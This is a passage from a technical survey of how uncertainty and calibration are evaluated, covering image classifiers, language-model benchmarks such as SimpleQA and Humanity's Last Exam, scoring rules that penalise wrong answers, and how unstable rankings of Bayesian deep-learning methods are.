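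*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the newest relabelling, found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed more than one class. A model that named a correct object in every photograph, always with 99% confidence, would be right at most 88% of the time by the original labels and would look overconfident by at least 11 percentage points.

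Human votes can also be a poor guide to the right probability. A review's sentiment may depend only on what readers think, but votes don't determine a snake's species. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a sidewinder. They confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model that can tell these snakes apart should be confident even if annotators split evenly. Beyer and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting the original label as a sixth vote on animal images, because ImageNet's makers had used expert websites.

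Votes also contain careless mistakes. On items with near-unanimous answers, ChaosNLI's annotators chose the agreed answer only about 92% of the time.

### Can a benchmark test the two kinds of uncertainty separately?

Votes give researchers something to compare with a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from the data. Methods that make several predictions, such as ensembles, also produce an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from what the model has not learned. The usual formula splits the entropy of the average prediction $\bar{p}$:

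$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If every network gives cat and dog 50% each, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the networks give cat 100% and half give dog 100%, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. If half give cat 90% and half give dog 90%, the aleatoric part is 0.33 and the epistemic part is 0.37.

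Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether this split works on real images. They compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a Wide ResNet 28-10 for CIFAR-10. They tuned each method, then ran the best version with five random seeds. They tested one method only on CIFAR-10 because it was too unstable on ImageNet.

The formula applies to twelve of the methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven. The two estimates measured nearly the same thing. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet and networks learn less about them. The researchers estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, using a different formula for the split.

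They also tested each kind of uncertainty directly, along with more familiar tasks. Different methods did best on different tasks. The ImageNet results included:

| What the task tests | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic uncertainty | AUROC for separating ordinary from mildly corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance was best |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | rank correlation with disagreement in the ReaL votes | nearly all methods scored 0.37 to 0.46, Mahalanobis distance about 0 |
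| Recognizing wrong answers | AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | two evidential methods were best |
| Calibration | ECE | temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation greatly improved on the unmodified network |

Evidential methods train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. The two in this test were less accurate than the other methods, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained network's weights could vary and averages over that range. The Mahalanobis detector was trained on the same mild corruptions used in the test, and its advantage disappeared on slightly stronger ones.

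Neither direct test isolates one kind of uncertainty. Blurring a photograph makes it less like the training images, but it also removes detail, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. In ReaL, raters never saw the half of the images on which all the networks agreed with the original label, so their votes can't show disagreement about those images. A photograph of two objects probably counts as ambiguous, even if nobody doubts what it shows.

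Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. When they combined an ordinary network's entropy with the Mahalanobis distance, the rank correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. They also warn against choosing methods based on their CIFAR-10 results, because the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the thirteen tasks.

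### Do uncertainty estimates transfer to new datasets?

In an earlier benchmark, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, tested whether uncertainty estimates learned on ImageNet still work on birds, cars and products sold online, without further training. The network has no outputs for these new classes, so the benchmark uses its features instead:

1. The network turns each image into a list of features and an uncertainty value.
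2. For each image, the benchmark finds the image with the most similar features and checks whether both belong to the same class.
3. AUROC then measures how often an image whose nearest neighbour has the wrong class gets a higher uncertainty than one whose neighbour has the right class.

The best of eleven methods scored 0.569, where guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary network trained on the new classes scored 0.68. A method that trains a network to predict its own loss came second with 0.568 and also produced some of the most useful features.

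Most of the models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet itself, but these scores hardly predicted performance on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The share of ImageNet images whose uncertainty rose after cropping was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

Kirchhof and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H and four other datasets with repeated human votes. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to be more uncertain about images that people disagreed on, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The benchmark may therefore be a useful substitute for human votes on datasets with only one label per image.

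### Is the split itself sound?

"Epistemic uncertainty" has several meanings. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares 14 methods on CIFAR-10H and other datasets with repeated votes, and finds that the best method depends on the test. Some tests measure how well a method detects out-of-distribution inputs, and others how well it picks useful examples to label next. A third kind measures regret, the part of the expected error on a particular input that a better model could remove. For the review with ten votes, the 99% forecast had an NLL of 1.85 and the best possible forecast scores 0.67, so the regret is 1.18. A method can be good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs without estimating regret well.

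Another objection, in both *JUCAL* (2026) and Gillis and Trappenberg, is that the boundary moves when a model receives different features. This is less of a problem inside a benchmark, where the inputs are fixed, but the boundary can still change with the kind of model.

Epistemic estimates can also fall when they should rise. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise as the model gets larger, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They tested deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential method. The estimates mostly fell with more data, but they also fell with larger models. The researchers attribute this to poor approximations of the ideal Bayesian calculation rather than to the entropy formula. Adding a training term meant to keep the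 estimate high when data are scarce restored both expected trends in ensembles.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) try to make the split testable in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted, and built 13 partly artificial datasets for which they can calculate the correct uncertainty under several definitions. The datasets don't rely on human votes, but success on them may not carry over to photographs or reviews.

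*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in models that predict human-readable concepts before answering. The epistemic estimate was related to the models' errors, and the aleatoric estimate to human disagreement, but only where labels recording that disagreement were available. The aleatoric estimate was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. This is somewhat surprising, because ambiguous inputs should cause more errors even in a perfect model.

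*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the source of a model's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the model has to give an answer. The source does matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for more training data. Training on more reviews could correct the model that gave 99% to "positive", but the ten readers would still disagree.

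## How is uncertainty tested in models that write their answers?

A language model that writes its answers doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so researchers can't take the highest softmax probability as its confidence. If someone asks when an album went gold, the model may write "October 23, 2018" or "23 October 2018". The model divides its probability between these wordings of the same date, so either one can have a low probability even when the date's total probability is high. A benchmark therefore needs a way to obtain a confidence score from the model and a way to decide whether a freely worded answer is right.

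Another language model usually grades the answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A ChatGPT model compares each response with a reference answer and grades the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, despite the hedge. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

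### Getting a confidence from written text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact answer $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ to a question $x$:

$$p(w_1, \ldots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, a three-token answer gets 86% and a twenty-token answer gets 36%. Averaging the probabilities instead removes most of this effect, but the average is not the probability that the answer is right.

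*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a way around the wording problem. The researchers showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence in the answer. A model with 52 billion parameters was quite well calibrated on this task. However, half of the proposed answers were correct and half were wrong options picked at random, which are probably easier to reject than the model's own mistakes.

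The simplest method is to ask the model to give a percentage confidence with its answer, as Wang and colleagues did for ratings of emotion. This works even when a company doesn't give users access to token probabilities.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. Suppose ten attempts produce "October 23, 2018" four times, "23 October 2018" three times and three other dates once each. The most common answer has a share of 40% if identical strings are counted, but 70% if answers are grouped by meaning. Entropy also measures agreement, with lower values meaning more agreement, and grouping reduces it from 1.42 to 0.94. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used the entropy of the grouped answers, called semantic entropy, to detect false answers. This method can miss common misconceptions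 that a model has learned, because the model can repeat them every time.

Percentages and shares of answers are on the same scale as accuracy, so researchers can score them with ECE or the Brier score. Entropy and per-token averages are not, so unless researchers convert them, they can only test how well these values rank answers.

### Comparing uncertainty methods on the same text

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) is a software library that brings many of these methods together. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, built a benchmark on it. The tasks include translation and summarization as well as question answering. A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so AUROC for separating right from wrong answers doesn't fit. The benchmark uses the prediction rejection ratio instead. It discards the most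 uncertain outputs first, tracks the average quality of the rest, and compares the area $A$ under this curve with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, four translations might have quality scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The best order discards the lowest-scoring translation first, and the average quality of the rest rises from 0.60 to 0.73, 0.90 and 1.0. A method that discards the 0.4 translation before the 0.2 one gets averages of 0.60, 0.67, 0.90 and 1.0, which gives a PRR of 0.92. A random order has a PRR of 0 on average whatever the overall quality, which avoids the problem that Galil and colleagues found with excess AURC. But PRR depends on the quality score. If a good translation gets a low score for unusual wording, a method that was rightly confident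 about it gets a lower PRR.

A long answer that mixes true and false statements, such as a biography with nine true statements and one false one, has no single correct confidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) therefore splits each response into individual claims and tests the calibration of each.

### Multiple-choice questions and GPT-4

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties. Each answer is a single letter, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D work like a classifier's output. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI used such questions to test GPT-4 before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

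In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why the earlier version was so well calibrated. Pretraining minimizes negative log-likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule. If the model could lower its loss by scaling all its high probabilities up or down, training would not have reached a minimum. This argument doesn't apply after reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective.

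Calibration lost during reinforcement learning from human feedback may be easy to restore. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that models looked very poorly calibrated after this training, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

Good calibration also doesn't stop a model from writing falsehoods. If a calibrated model has never seen someone's birthday, it may spread its probability over 365 dates, but it still writes one, which is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

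### SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A check by a third person suggested that about 3% of the questions are faulty. These are some of the 2024 results, in percent, with a last column calculated from them:

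| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct minus incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | −14.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | −81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o got more answers right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it attempted almost every question and made far more mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores 0, Sonnet scores higher than GPT-4o. So does Haiku, which got few answers right but usually declined. All five models scored below 0, so they did worse than a model that declined every question.

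Wei and colleagues combined accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. With $C$ correct answers and $A$ attempts on $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

An extra attempt with a chance $q$ of being right adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it tends to raise the F-score $F$ whenever $q > F/2$. GPT-4o's F-score was 38%, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would tend to raise it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for errors as an alternative.

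They also tested calibration by asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage. All the models overstated it, the larger ones less so. In a second test, they asked each question 100 times. The more often the most frequent answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right, and for o1-preview, that answer's share of the 100 responses roughly matched its accuracy. They grouped the answers by matching text, so some answers with the same meaning may have counted as different.

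### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of difficult questions from academic experts, of which 2,500 remain in the final version. The model writes an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model, o3-mini, judges the answer. The calibration error resembles ECE but takes the root of the mean squared gap:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right)^2}$$

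Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), ranks models by accuracy and shows the calibration error beside it. When the exam came out, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, the most accurate model had reached 25% accuracy with a calibration error of 50%. The lowest calibration error on the list was 34%, for a model with 20% accuracy.

An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026. The last column below adds the error that each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer:

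| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini's calibration error was far lower than Llama's, but nearly all of this difference could come from Gemini's higher accuracy. Gemini's error was only 4 points lower than it would have been if the model had reported 100% confidence in every answer. For Claude and GPT-5 Pro, the same difference was about 20 points. The RMS calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Claude's average confidence was at most about 80%.

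The exam probably overstates how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models got wrong, and this filter favours questions on which models are confidently wrong, as does SimpleQA's. Wrong reference answers also make a model look overconfident, as they do on ImageNet. FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of the exam and finds that the faults bias both accuracy and calibration results. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed a "Diamond" version with a top accuracy of 60.6%, but its overview did not report calibration errors.

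A model can have a low calibration error and still often state falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and 100% if they are all correct. Users who ignore the stated percentages would be much better off with the model that answers correctly.

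### Questions that should not get an answer

Every question on SimpleQA has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it, but some questions can't be answered as asked. "How long is the flight?" leaves out the route, and "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?" wrongly assumes that he did. A confident answer to either question is wrong, so the model should point out the problem or ask for more information.

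*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models abstain from answering, using 20 datasets that cover unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get much of their training.

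A plausible reason is that this training usually rewards a correct final answer and gives no reward for saying that a problem has no solution. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that the internal workings of reasoning models reflect whether a problem is solvable, but that the models still fail to abstain.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

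Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage the same behaviour. Suppose a model's best answer has a chance $q$ of being right. On a test that counts only correct answers, its expected score for answering is

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$$

A blank scores 0, so a guess never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever $q$, the chance that the guess is right, is above zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those, it gets 40% accuracy and makes no errors. If it guesses, it gets 46% accuracy and makes 540 errors on average, and the leaderboard ranks it higher.

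Now let each error cost $L$ points. Answering pays only if

$$q - L(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, the test should therefore charge

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 10% guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 |
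| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula, but the 2026 paper gives 3.) With this penalty, the model that guesses on the 600 questions would score −1,160 points, and the one that declines would score 400.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school exams have used. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, to set how confident a model should be before it answers, and doing this in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Repeating a test at several confidence thresholds also checks calibration without asking the model for a percentage, since a well-calibrated model should decline to answer when its chance of being correct is below the threshold.

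"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveyed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, asks a judge to rate responses from 1 to 10. A response that admits not knowing the answer may get a 3 or 4, while a fair response with false statements may get a 5 or 6.

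### What happens when the penalty is stated?

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues first compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA with no scoring rule in the prompt, and then told the models that errors cost nothing:

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Incorrect | Not answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
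| GPT-5-mini | errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty. The extra guesses also show that its earlier caution was justified. It answered about another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without instructions.

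The researchers then tested a simple safeguard on four larger models in February 2026. Each model answered twice, and if its two answers disagreed, it abstained. These are average scores per question:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with safeguard | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
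| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with safeguard | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with safeguard | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguard | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When errors were penalized, it improved all four models' scores. Stating the scoring rule also helped, especially for Grok 4 and GPT-5. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a step that picked the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy slightly.

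The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws the same distinction for open language models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and science questions with penalties of up to 100 points. They almost never abstained, although at 100 points answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence.

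### Objections to the incentive argument

The most basic objection is that a score can't give a model knowledge it lacks. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model cannot detect when its text has no basis in fact. If so, "I don't know" is another pattern learned from training data, and better benchmarks would change how often it appears but not whether it appears on the questions the model would get wrong. Two findings are evidence against the strong version of this claim. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have got wrong, and answers that a model repeats more often are more likely to be right. The objection is stronger for models that have learned a falsehood thoroughly, because they give the same wrong answer consistently.

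If incentives matter, changing the reward during training should work better than changing the prompt. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried this by rewarding models for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that the reward shapes the behaviour, though it doesn't show that public leaderboards determine the rewards AI companies use.

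Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some problems. Real users rarely state how harmful an error would be, so a model that follows a stated rule may still misjudge this in ordinary use. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out partial answers and phrases such as "I would guess". Any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary too, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

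### Which leaderboards penalize errors?

The clearest example is a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses this kind of net score.

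Scores have risen quickly. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The top three were then Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

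The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score 8 points higher than Fable's, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1 for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

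A model can easily lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in version 1.1, at 4%, but did not reach the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Some newer tests of AI agents reward related behaviour. HiL-Bench, which Scale Labs listed in October 2026, measures whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks for it. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark gives no credit for work that contains a serious false statement, even if the work meets every other requirement. Unlike a net score, this rule gives a false statement the same score as unfinished work, which is zero.

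## Do rankings of uncertainty methods hold up?

Deep ensembles did best in Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison under distribution shift, but they did not help the text classifiers that Seligmann and colleagues tested. Monte Carlo dropout made ImageNet classifiers better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Some of these conflicting results reflect real differences between tasks, while others come from how researchers ran the comparison or from chance.

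### Unequal comparisons

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule, but it can give a misleading ranking if some methods only need a different temperature. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with ensembles that used test-time augmentation, in which each network received a different random crop of the photograph. The random crops improved accuracy but worsened NLL, so the ordinary ensembles ranked higher. Tuning the temperature separately for each ensemble reversed the order.

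Ashukha and colleagues therefore recommend comparing NLL only after tuning every method's temperature. To do this without giving up training images, they split the test set in half at random, tune the temperature on one half, score the other half, and then swap the halves. They average the results over five random splits. On CIFAR-10, tuning removed much of the apparent advantage of dropout, variational networks and the Laplace approximation. After tuning, a single ordinary network came close to all three on every architecture except VGG16, an older convolutional design.

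The tuned score's correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, so once temperature scaling has removed most of the miscalibration, the remaining ranking is largely by accuracy. The tuned score also doesn't help users who have no labelled data for tuning, or whose data will shift after tuning.

Ashukha and colleagues also object to comparing models by their AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, because each model makes different mistakes. Suppose model X makes 100 mistakes and has an AUROC of 0.80. Model Y makes the same 100 mistakes, plus another 100 on which its confidence is lower than on any right answer. Y's AUROC is about 0.90, which is higher only because the extra mistakes are easy to detect. Comparing error rates after removing the same number of each model's least confident answers avoids this problem, since the first 100 answers removed from Y are its extra mistakes. The objection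 doesn't apply to detecting out-of-distribution images, where every model is tested on separating the same two groups of images.

### How many networks is a method worth?

Methods that average predictions also differ in how many predictions they average. Ashukha and colleagues made them comparable with the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of separately trained networks needed to match a method's tuned NLL. To measure it, they trained more than 100 copies of each network on the CIFAR datasets. These are the results when each method averages 100 predictions:

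| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 6.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Variational network | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | not tested |

A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at intervals during a long training run, and increases the size of the training steps after each copy so that the next copy has different weights. Cyclical SGLD is similar but adds random noise. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through late in training and draws new sets of weights from it.

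Across architectures, methods that reach several different solutions did better than methods that sample around one. On VGG16, averaging 100 dropout predictions did no better than one ordinary network. The order within the leading group changed between datasets. Snapshot ensembles did better than cyclical SGLD with all four networks on CIFAR-10, but worse with three of the four on CIFAR-100.

The ranking also depends on whether researchers compare methods at equal amounts of training or equal computation per prediction. On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save copies of the model during training matched the quality of deep ensembles with a half to a fifth of the training, but they could need up to 25 times as much computation per prediction. A deep ensemble might therefore suit a company that answers millions of queries better than a researcher with one graphics card.

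### Small regression datasets

Many papers on Bayesian neural networks test them on small datasets named after the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. The papers that introduced Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both used them. The tasks are regression, in which the model predicts a number. The datasets include the energy needs of 768 buildings, the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, the drag on yacht hulls in 308 tests, and 8,192 positions of a simulated robot arm (Kin8nm).

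In regression, the model's output is a probability distribution over numbers, usually a bell curve. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares this distribution with the true value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the probability that the model gives to values up to $z$. Lower scores are better. If the model puts all its probability on one number, the score is the distance between that number and the true value.

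Suppose two models both predict a concrete strength of 40, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. If the true strength is 40, their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) are 1.2 and 0.2. Lower is better, so the more confident model wins. If the true strength is 50, the scores are 7.3 and 9.4, and the more confident model loses. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is also a proper score, but when the true strength is 50 it gives 4.5 and 50.9. NLL therefore varies much more than CRPS when training sets are small.

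Researchers also report interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's 90% intervals. It should be close to 90%. Coverage doesn't show whether the intervals are needlessly wide, so researchers usually report average width too.

### The winner changes with the amount of data

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, tested how far such comparisons depend on which training examples a researcher happens to draw. They used the four UCI datasets above and an artificial one. For each training size from 30 to 500, they drew 50 random training sets, trained six methods on each, and scored them on a fixed test set. A statistical model then estimated the probability that one method has a better average CRPS than another. These are the probabilities that Monte Carlo dropout beats deep ensembles:

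| Training examples | Artificial | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | too few data |
| 500 | 1.00 | too few data | 0.95 | 1.00 | too few data |

On the Energy data, the probability was 1.000 with 50 training examples and 0.019 with 200. With 50 examples, the average CRPS was 0.139 for dropout and 0.164 for ensembles. With 200, it was 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for ensembles. A paper that tested only one of these sizes would have reported a clear winner, but which method won would have depended on the size it tested.

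The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Conformal prediction, one of the six methods, sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out examples. With 30 examples of the artificial data, it had the best NLL of the six but the second-worst CRPS.

Some of the reversals may come from how the researchers trained the networks. With 50 training examples, a single network's 90% intervals contained at most 0.1% of the true values on every UCI dataset, and the ensembles were made of such networks. More data should not make a properly trained ensemble worse, but on Kin8nm the ensembles' CRPS worsened from 0.466 to 0.537 as the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, while dropout's improved from 0.427 to 0.251.

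Another oddity in the Concrete results is that the coverage of conformal prediction fell from 93% with 30 examples to 59% with 500. The method guarantees an average coverage of at least 90% if the training and test cases come from the same source, so the held-out concrete samples may differ systematically from the others, or the code may contain an error. If the samples do differ, Concrete is partly a test of distribution shift, which would make its unclear ranking harder to interpret.

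### How large a difference can one comparison detect?

A probability of 1.000 that dropout is better refers to its average over many training sets. A researcher who draws only one training set may still see the ensemble win. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a new comparison would show in the right direction 80% of the time:

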